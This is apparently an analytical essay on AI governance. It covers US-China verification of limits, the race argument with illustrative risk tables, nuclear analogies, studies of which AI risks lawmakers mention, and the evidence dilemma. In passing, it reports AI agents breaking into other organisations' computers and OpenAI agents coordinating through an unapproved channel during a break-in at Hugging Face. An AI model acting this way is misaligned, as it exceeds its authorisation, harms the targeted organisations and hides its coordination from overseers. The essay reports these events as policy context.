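Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that they searched for statements recognizing extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about whether those risks are plausible. Their collection therefore doesn't show how common such views are in Beijing. They also had no access to private discussions, and several of their most striking Chinese quotations come from scientists rather than the government, including one scholar's warning that a future superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants.

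China also has selfish reasons to talk about restraint. A country that is behind in AI gains when the leader slows down, and China objects to the American export controls that keep the best chips from its companies. Its 2023 governance initiative asked countries to share AI technology on open-source terms, which would help a follower catch up. But selfish reasons can make an agreement more likely to last, since a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI, or losing power at home because of it, would want limits for its own sake.

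### Limits that each side could check

A verified agreement requires only that each government could detect cheating in time to respond, even if neither believes the other. Inspectors could look for the hardware used to train the most capable models, since training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. But better methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit that was safe one year might be too loose the next. Counting the chips in a building also would not show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, both countries would have to let foreigners look closely at some of their most valuable computers.

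The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent and a discouraging one, both from 1972. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles, each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

A government that believes the winner of the race will dominate the world has a strong motive to sign an agreement and carry on in secret. That motive is much weaker if the government believes a rushed superintelligence might escape and destroy whoever builds it. Scientists from both countries have tried to spread the second belief. At meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Chinese and Western researchers, who did not speak for their governments, asked for red lines that, "if crossed, mandate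 immediate termination of an AI system".

Amodei said he would accept a pause if everyone could verify it and it was "truly global", including China, but he thought this unlikely. He therefore wants democracies to use strong regulation to slow their own companies, while restricting chip exports, stopping distillation and improving security at laboratories to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". In his view, rules need not endanger the United States even though China will probably not restrain itself, because the United States can slow China as well as its own companies.

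### The race argument at its best

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and that some rules are sensible, yet still argue that rules binding only the more careful country may leave the less careful one in control of the most dangerous technology, increasing the risk they were meant to reduce. Anthropic makes a related case in two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has protected its lead in computing power, democracies set the norms for AI, and talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed. In the other, the United States has failed to act and Chinese companies have taken advantage. In this argument, the lead is useful partly because the leader can give up some of it to work on safety.

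Invented figures help to show when this argument works. Let *p* be the chance that the United States is first to build a very powerful system, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if China is first:

overall risk = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that American developers have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if they rush and a 5 per cent chance if they are careful. For Chinese developers, the figures are 20 per cent if they rush and 10 per cent if they are careful.

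| Policy | Chance US is first | Risk if US is first | Risk if China is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Light US rules | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Strict US rules | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Verified limits on both | 90% | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |

On these figures, American rules reduce the risk if the United States keeps a better than 60 per cent chance of being first. Only light rules meet this condition, so the race argument holds against Sanders's pause, if America pauses alone, but not against Lieu's shutdown bill. Verified limits on both countries are better than anything one country can do alone.

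The result depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks China is. Someone who regards Chinese dominance as a catastrophe in itself might raise the 20 per cent to 40. The total risk would then be 13 per cent with no rules, 12 with light rules and 22.5 with strict ones. But if Chinese developers are no more dangerous than rushed American ones, even strict rules lower the total, from 10 per cent to 7.5. Politicians who invoke the race seldom explain why they think a Chinese system would be more likely to go wrong. That danger calls for different precautions from the danger that the system would serve a government they dislike.

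### The nuclear comparison

Slotkin's comparison with nuclear power also depends on three premises: nuclear technology was new and dangerous, the United States limited it during a contest with a hostile power, and AI is similar enough for the country to do the same again.

A historical precedent supports her argument about limits. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the atomic bomb and later developed ways to decide how much risk from nuclear power the public should accept. He proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He did this during an arms race, which he did not think excused a looser standard. Starr also thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure the risk and the public's representatives should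 decide how much was acceptable, a view much like the one behind Karpf's complaint about Amodei.

Starr's limit is strict by the standards of the AI debate. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years would expose each person to an average annual risk of 200 in a million, double his maximum. However, engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from data on thousands of valves, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such existential risks as speculative and want regulators to concentrate on systems with a definite use, whose failures they can measure.

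The precedent is weaker evidence that a country can slow a race. Reactor standards protected Americans from accidents at American nuclear plants, but they did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads. The treaties limiting those warheads came decades later, after crises had frightened both governments.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter for control. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can detect, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. The American government owned the early nuclear programme, but private companies build AI and sell it to the public. Khlaaf and Myers West add that AI is not itself a weapon, and that developers have used talk of a nuclear-style arms race to escape the safety standards that the nuclear arms race produced. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has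 to uranium, so the nuclear comparison fits the computers better than the models that run on them.

Slotkin wants a joint committee of both chambers on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Congress created that committee three years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb, so supervision began before a rival had caught up. The committee had real power and access to secrets, while AI now falls under so many committees that none can act quickly. But critics came to think the atomic energy committee was too close to the industry it supervised, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, has a similar fear about AI, and told Amodei that technology executives write the laws that govern them and pay for politicians' campaigns.

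### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Some of the race argument's assumptions were already common in the Senate before Vance spoke in Paris. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of the testimony into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up.

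One argument is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the senators he hoped future tools would help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but said current systems could not. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limit.

Another argument is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", although two of the experts testifying that day had signed a letter asking for one.

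Leach calls the last belief AI nationalism. On this view, American companies build technology that carries American values, and heavy regulation is a feature of foreign systems. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned the senators against the "Chinese model approach" to regulation. Dally wanted them to weigh the dangers of misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthened democracy.

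Leach sees a contradiction in witnesses' descriptions of AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that regulation might halt it. The race argument could resolve this, because a person can consistently believe that somebody will certainly build advanced AI and that a bad law could stop Americans from being the ones who do. But that position depends entirely on the claim that rivals will not restrain themselves, and the speakers in Leach's examples assume this far more than they argue for it.

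She is openly critical. The title calls the shared beliefs misunderstandings, and she set out to find ideas that serve the industry's power. She also says that AI models copy existing knowledge but cannot produce new knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical conjectures that AI has since proved. A reader can reject that claim and still accept her account of what people said at the hearings.

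The study also gives two different totals for the witnesses. She writes in her account of the method that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21 names, but her findings put industry representatives at "ten of sixteen participants", or 63 per cent. The difference matters because she describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Her own labels place 8 of the 21, or 38 per cent, solely in the industry. The share rises to 52 per cent if we add three people who were partly in the industry, and to 62 per cent if we also add two she labels as formerly in it. One of those two, William Saunders, had left OpenAI and appeared at a hearing for insiders, so it is odd to count him as representing the industry.

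Leach's quotations show that witnesses or senators expressed each of the three beliefs, but she does not count how often they did so or how often anyone disagreed. To find out whether the beliefs dominated, somebody would have to code all 15 hours, including the passages that do not fit them.

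## Which threats policymakers name most

Unlike Leach, other researchers have counted how often policymakers name particular dangers. They used speeches in national parliaments, US federal documents, reports by American state committees, statements by African governments and a survey of local US officials. Parliaments, state committees and African governments all say more about AI's benefits than its dangers. American officials write most about familiar dangers, such as security flaws, bias and breaches of privacy. They seldom mention AI escaping human control, but inequality and worse jobs appear just as rarely in federal documents.

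These studies mostly measure which threats policymakers mention, not how much they worry about them or what they do about them. A minister can worry about a danger without raising it in a speech, and a bill can mention a danger without addressing it.

### Speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these in many languages for words connected with AI, automation and algorithms, and found matches in 19,411, or 1.3 per cent. A language model read the matching speeches and classed 5,317 as being about AI and work. In 3,076 of those, the speaker linked AI directly to matters such as jobs, wages or control at work. In the rest, the link was looser, for example through productivity.

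The study does not show that the remaining 14,094 candidate speeches are about safety. Chueri and Törnberg made the word search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover ones they had missed, so some of these speeches may barely concern AI. Others are about AI, but the published counts show only that they were not about work. They could deal with cancer screening, military drones or cheating in schools, and they could be enthusiastic about the technology. The number that warn about cyberattacks or loss of control could be anywhere from none to thousands.

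The parties raise AI and work in their speeches about equally often, but they describe it very differently.

| Party family | Diagnosis | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine in ten speeches, opportunity in fewer than one in three | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement and investment |
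| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives, radical right | Opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |

The shares for threat and opportunity can add up to more than 100 per cent because one speech may contain both. Across all parties, enablement and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the responses speakers mentioned, followed by regulation and restriction (21.8 per cent), training (20.6 per cent) and compensation (2.3 per cent). Bernie Sanders's proposal for a shorter working week with no loss of pay falls under compensation, the least common category.

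Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs machines could take over are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Parties in government are somewhat more positive about AI than parties in opposition.

Speeches that described a threat leaned strongly towards regulation and restriction, but the threats varied. About 53 per cent of what speakers said about threats concerned lost jobs and income, and 20 per cent concerned control over workers. Another 15 per cent concerned falling behind in the AI economy, which is a worry about having too little AI, and the rest concerned a shortage of skills. Calls for regulation also varied. The largest group, 36 per cent, concerned copyright, the media and creative work, while only 13 per cent concerned matters such as software that manages employees.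 These breakdowns come from an exploratory analysis that groups similar summaries, so they are less reliable than the main categories.

The model agreed with the lead human coder about whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8 per cent of 538 cases. It agreed with a second coder in 85.8 per cent of 190 cases that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The study's main limit is that it examines only speeches about work, so it cannot show whether legislators worry more about jobs than about anything else.

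### How often federal documents mention each risk

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a ranking of different dangers. It covers 684 US federal documents on AI whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, came between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They include laws in force, bills that never passed, executive orders and other agency documents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 risks by whether it omitted the risk, mentioned it briefly, or described specific measures against it.

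The researchers use these scores to calculate breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that treat it in detail. Of the 684 documents, 112 mention the risk of cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, a breadth of 16.4 per cent. Of those 112, 48 describe measures in detail, which is a depth of 43 per cent and about 7 per cent of all the documents.

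| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
| Races that lead to unsafe releases | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 39% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
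| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 43% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 5% |

Nearly half the documents mention security flaws in AI systems, but most do so in no more than a few sentences. Far fewer discuss weapons and cyberattacks, though they cover them in more detail.

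Only 36 documents mention inequality and worse jobs, a category that includes the most familiar warning about AI, job losses from automation. About as many mention AI pursuing its own goals. The figure for jobs and inequality is low partly because a document counts only if it addresses the risk itself. A bill that paid for training courses without mentioning lost jobs would presumably not count. Only nine documents mention dangers from AI agents that interact with one another. Six months after the study's cut-off date, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unapproved channel during the break-in at Hugging Face.

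The appendix of Hung and colleagues also swaps the description of fraud with that of weapons and cyberattacks. If the counts are swapped too, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks (23.4 per cent) and 112 mention fraud. Either way, both come up far more often than AI with goals of its own.

These totals count every document equally, so a flood forecasting law that lets research fellows at the National Weather Service study uses of AI carries the same weight as a major executive order. The model's scores are another source of error, since the project compared models with expert reviewers on only six documents before using a model to score the whole collection.

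### The gap for finance

Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with ratings from 272 experts, who had scored how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk from 1 to 5. Finance and insurance received a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 93 documents (13.6 per cent) mention the sector, while 415 mention national security and 392 mention the rest of public administration.

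To measure the mismatch, the researchers convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

Finance appears in 20 per cent of the documents that the study counts under fraud. With the top rating of 5, the gap is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. The gap would be zero only if every document about fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would expect. Almost every sector therefore shows a gap, and only the ranking means much. Finance has the widest gap when the researchers measure breadth alone, and finance and healthcare have the widest when they include depth.

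This ranking does not show that banks lack supervision, because the collection leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, and finance and healthcare have many of those. The 20 per cent figure may also reflect a mix-up between fraud and weapons. If it really describes documents about weapons and cyberattacks, it is less surprising that so few of them mention banks.

### What state committees leave out

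American states have set up committees to study AI, and *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the 18 reports they had published with the research literature. It uses the same list of 24 risks as Hung and colleagues. None of the reports mentions AI pursuing its own goals, although 48 per cent of the research documents do. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 57 per cent of the research documents and, according to the study's table, 16 per cent of the reports. The text gives 13 per cent for the reports, but the table is more likely to be right, because three reports out of 18 is about 17 per cent and no whole number of reports comes to 13.

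The research documents were written to classify AI's risks, so they tended to list many. That doesn't fully explain why the committees left out the danger that specialists find most alarming, because the committees mentioned some more ordinary dangers about as often as researchers did. Fraud appears in 44 per cent of the committees' reports and 40 per cent of the research, and inequality and worse jobs appear in 44 and 41 per cent respectively.

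The committees' instructions may be part of the reason. Eleven of the 18 committees were looking for ways to help their state's economy, and ten for ways to improve government services. A committee looking for uses for AI in a government office has little reason to discuss human extinction. The reports also cover benefits more fully than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points for how well it covered the benefits in a sector and up to two for the risks, for a maximum of 36 points each across the 18 reports. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The reports mention no risks for agriculture.

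The order of the risks within each of the two American studies is a better guide to priorities than a comparison of their percentages. State committees mention inequality and jobs more than twice as often as weapons and cyberattacks, while federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks about three times as often as inequality and jobs. This is roughly what one would expect, since the federal government is responsible for defence. The state figure for jobs, 44 per cent, is about eight times the federal figure of 5.3 per cent, but this doesn't show that states care eight times as much about jobs. A committee report surveys the whole subject, sometimes over 100 pages, while a federal document may be one section of a bill, and longer, more general texts mention more of everything.

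### Grades for African governments

In a much smaller study, Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and other statements by ten African governments and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of the Union and 13 countries. They graded each government instead of counting mentions. All 14 strategies got "high" for their emphasis on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's got "high" for attention to safety, while six got "low" (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania).

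Governments sometimes pay more attention to safety in their strategies than in their speeches. Ethiopia's strategy scored "medium to high" on safety and its speeches "low", while Nigeria's strategy scored "high" and its speeches "medium". Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to describe aspirations that governments may lack the capacity to carry out, so studying only the strategies would give too favourable a picture.

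Two people graded a few dozen texts by judgement, so other readers might well grade them differently. The selection includes only statements mainly about AI, which favours governments that talk about AI at all, and it leaves out some statements that the authors could not get translated. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the average African government probably pays less attention to safety than those in the selection.

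### What local officials expect when someone asks

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 1,028 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. About half answered in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the rest a year later.

| Expected effect of AI | Share who expect it |
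|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Less secure data | 64% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| Greater chance of war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker American democracy | 53% |
| Fewer jobs in their community | 48% |

More officials expected AI to increase the likelihood of a great-power war than expected it to reduce local jobs. About 55 per cent expected physical health to get worse, and 48 per cent expected the same of quality of life. For mental health, the study reports 63 per cent in its summary but 49 per cent in its results. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans.

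The researchers supplied the list of dangers, so the answers do not show which ones officials would have named unprompted. An official who had never connected AI with war could still agree that it makes war more likely, and about a quarter answered "don't know" to that question. None of the 17 questions about AI's effects was about a system that people could not control. The officials also had little at stake, since 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years.

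Democrats and Republicans in this survey expected much the same effects from AI but disagreed about what to do. In the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, parties disagreed even about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. The two studies cover different countries and levels of government, which may be enough to explain the difference. But politicians give speeches for an audience, and those who privately share a worry may have party reasons to talk about something else.

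### What each method can show

| Study | Material | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chueri and Törnberg | Parliamentary speeches | How parties describe AI's effects on work, and how this changes over time | How work ranks against other dangers |
| Hung and colleagues | Federal documents | How often and how fully officials write about each of 24 risks | How well the law already covers them |
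| Migineishvili and colleagues | State committee reports | Which risks a general survey of AI leaves out | How seriously a committee took a risk it mentioned |
| Iluobe and Selvan | African statements and strategies | Differences in emphasis between governments | How often each danger comes up |
| Hatz and colleagues | Survey answers | What officials expect when asked | What they would raise unprompted |

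All the material also predates the events of summer and autumn 2026. The speeches stop in April 2026, the federal documents in January 2026 and the survey in 2023. None of these studies covers the debate in Congress that followed the break-in at Hugging Face, when members of both parties talked about shutdown switches and catastrophic risk. Officials have probably paid more attention to loss of control since then, and the older counts are still useful as a baseline for measuring any increase.

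### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. A committee of Britain's House of Lords made the same objection, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but it accepted that it could not rule out a catastrophe.

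Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it creates hype about AI and attracts investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

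The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. But ChatGPT is a better explanation for both trends than either is for the other, since it showed investors that the technology could sell and made researchers worry about where it was heading. The extra money could also pay for work on present problems.

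Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they probably would be even without fears of AI pursuing its own goals. Tobacco and energy companies had great influence over the rules for their industries, and they gained it while playing down the dangers of their products. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors to the state committee came from industry and three from civic groups. None of the 18 state reports mentions AI pursuing its own goals, so policymakers evidently do not need that fear to consult industry.

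The claim that companies steer discussion towards the future has become stronger since Swoboda and colleagues examined it in January 2025. They found little sign that companies did this consistently, and noted that Google had withdrawn an image generator over biased and historically inaccurate pictures, an immediate embarrassment. In September 2026, however, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slower development because of what future systems might do. Their companies' own AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers, so present harm was also part of their argument.

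Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The examples are well chosen but few, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Document counts are a broader test, and they mostly support the same conclusion, that fear of uncontrollable AI has not taken over lawmaking. That fear appears in 5.6 per cent of the federal documents and in none of the state reports. Privacy, fraud and discrimination all come up more often. Present harms such as inequality and environmental damage get as little attention in the federal documents as loss of control does.

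The result is less clear if "catastrophe" includes weapons and mass harm. At least 112 federal documents mention those risks, more than mention discrimination, and detailed coverage of them is more common than for almost any other risk. But this category also includes cyberattacks, which are already happening and which the House of Lords committee listed among the nearer dangers. Critics therefore prioritize some of the same risks they call a distraction.

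The second premise also assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, which is only sometimes true. Cleaning bias out of training data may do little to prevent a takeover, so a government with money for one project has to choose. But one law can deal with both dangers, for example by requiring independent tests for bias and for dangerous abilities. The federal figures put a rough limit on how much attention could have been lost. If each of the 38 documents on AI pursuing its own goals had displaced one on inequality and jobs, the total for inequality and jobs would otherwise have been 74 instead of 36, or 11 per cent of the collection. Attention to this neglected subject would have doubled, but the subject would still have been a minor one. The real effect is surely smaller, because a document can mention both.

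Among the studies that count what officials say or write, only Chueri and Törnberg's gives figures for separate years. Candidate AI speeches rose from 1.06 per cent of all parliamentary speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, and the share of these candidates that dealt with AI and work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying the two shares shows that speeches on AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speeches, in the years when warnings of catastrophe became common. This counts against the idea that such warnings pushed work aside. But many of those speeches celebrated AI, so attention to harm may have grown more slowly, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the warnings.

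### The experiments on the public

The best direct evidence on whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms concerns ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, after publicly registering their plans. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. If the catastrophic headlines distract people, those who read them should worry less about present harms such as bias.

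*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Emma Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

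In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how to mobilise the public. They argue that concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and harm to mental health, whereas campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting engagement. If people hardly respond to talk of extinction, it is unlikely to distract them from AI's other threats.

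Neither study can detect a slow effect. Reading a few headlines is very different from following the news for years, and people might gradually lose interest in bias even if one session makes no difference.

### Why public attention is not legislative attention

People answering a survey can say they are very worried about both bias and extinction, but legislators have a limited number of hearings, staff and days in session. If a committee spends five of its 20 hearing days a year on loss of control, it has five fewer days to discuss discrimination, even if its members care about discrimination as much as before.

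Officials could also shift their priorities without the public noticing. A ministry might move four of its five AI specialists from checking welfare software for bias to testing advanced models. People whom the software had wrongly refused benefits would then wait longer for help, but an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's would find no distraction because voters would be as worried about bias as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

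Legislators also take cues from people other than the average voter, including party leaders, lobbyists, expert advisers and journalists. News coverage does not closely match the federal documents. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between 2022 and 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37 per cent of the American articles, more than any other group. That broad group includes races between developers and failures of governance, which federal documents mention often, but also inequality, environmental damage and concentration of power, each of which appears in fewer than 6 per cent of the federal documents.

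Politicians from different parties may not see the same news about AI. In right-wing American outlets, 43 per cent of the articles dealt with malicious use of AI and 26 per cent with socioeconomic and environmental harms. In left-wing outlets, the figures were 36 and 37 per cent.

Researchers could test the objection on legislators by following the same committees from 2021 onwards and recording how many hearings, staff and amendments each danger received before and after the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023. Hung and colleagues publish totals for the whole six years, which can't be used to detect such a change. Researchers could also randomly assign legislators' offices to briefings on either catastrophic risks or present harms, then count the questions and bills each group produced.

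## How much evidence should come before rules

Lawmakers who are unsure how dangerous advanced AI is face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules and then struggle to repeal them, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to harm they could have prevented. Waiting is risky because AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects emerges slowly and major laws usually take years to pass.

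A rule written early can miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Some governments placed extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than regulators expected. Waiting for more evidence is also risky. Once a developer has released a downloadable model, nobody can recall it, so later evidence that it is dangerous comes too late.

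In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) used the same term but emphasised only the danger of waiting until the evidence exists, when it may be too late to act on it. UN News (2026) reported that at the launch António Guterres told governments "do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know". The second remark is in tension with the panel's point that governments will have to decide before they know.

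### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this problem for technology in general in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is because people and institutions have by then adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those who gain from it resist change.

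A hospital that has used an AI model for a month to read scans can drop it with little trouble. After ten years, dropping it may be harder, because the hospital may have fewer radiologists and the model's supplier may have lobbyists.

Governments can still control a technology after it is entrenched, even if doing so is costly and slow. They phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer long after industry had come to depend on them. Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think his readers neglect. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and rely on many small units instead of a few large ones. A government following this advice would worry if its hospitals and banks all depended on two or three AI models, even if it had no idea what might go wrong with them. *Radical Optionality* similarly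 argues that governments should now build the capacity to oversee the most powerful AI systems, because nobody knows what those systems will be able to do.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose that a rule costs society 1 unit a year and halves the yearly chance of a loss of 1,000 units. If the chance without the rule is *p*, the rule breaks even when

0.5 × p × 1,000 = 1, or p = 0.2%

| Yearly chance without the rule | Average loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Net gain |
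|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1 | −0.95 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | +4 |

Suppose nobody knows whether the chance is 0.01 or 1 per cent. An official who thinks the two equally likely can average them to get about 0.5 per cent, and should pass the rule. The rule is worth having as long as the higher figure has at least a 19 per cent chance of being right, because a needless rule wastes 0.95 units a year, while going without a useful one loses 4.

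Waiting to see whether disaster strikes would not settle the matter. Even if the yearly chance is 1 per cent, there is a 60 per cent chance of no disaster in 50 years. After 50 years without one, an official who began by thinking the higher and lower figures equally likely should still give the higher one a 38 per cent chance, which is more than enough to justify the rule.

The case for the rule is stronger if the loss is irreversible. Suppose the disaster costs 1,000 units every year from then on, because the country never recovers. Over 50 years that comes to 50,000 units, and the break-even chance falls to 0.004 per cent. Both estimates are above that, so the experts' disagreement no longer affects the decision.

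Rules can be hard to reverse too. In the example of the 1,000-unit loss, suppose that research will reveal the true chance in five years. If the government acts now and the danger turns out to be small, it wastes 4.75 units before it repeals the rule. If it waits and the danger turns out to be large, it forgoes 20 units. With even odds, acting now is better. But if the rule would stay in force for 50 years whatever the research showed, a needless rule would waste 47.5 units, and waiting would be better. An expiry date can therefore make an early rule worth passing.

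The answer also depends on how well the rule works. If it reduces the chance of disaster by a tenth instead of half, the break-even point rises to 1 per cent. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues more generally that the case for any action on AI safety depends on how likely it is to prevent the catastrophe, which we can't learn from a high estimate of the danger.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar cases nor a precise model. Their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This criticism is fair, and the average of two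 guesses is not a measurement. However, a government that declines to pass the rule in this example is acting as if the chance were below 0.2 per cent, whether or not it has made an estimate.

### What past warnings can show

Since nobody can calculate the chance directly, people may look to how often past warnings about technology proved right. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could cause the seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets to fail. Managers launched anyway, and all seven people on board died. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that Challenger had already flown successfully nine times, which made the warnings easier to neglect. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of failure on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one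 time in twenty.

In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements showed that it would miss. This was a false alarm only in a loose sense, since an event with a 2 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. The response took little more than telescope time. Other false alarms have had more serious consequences. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and a small number of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

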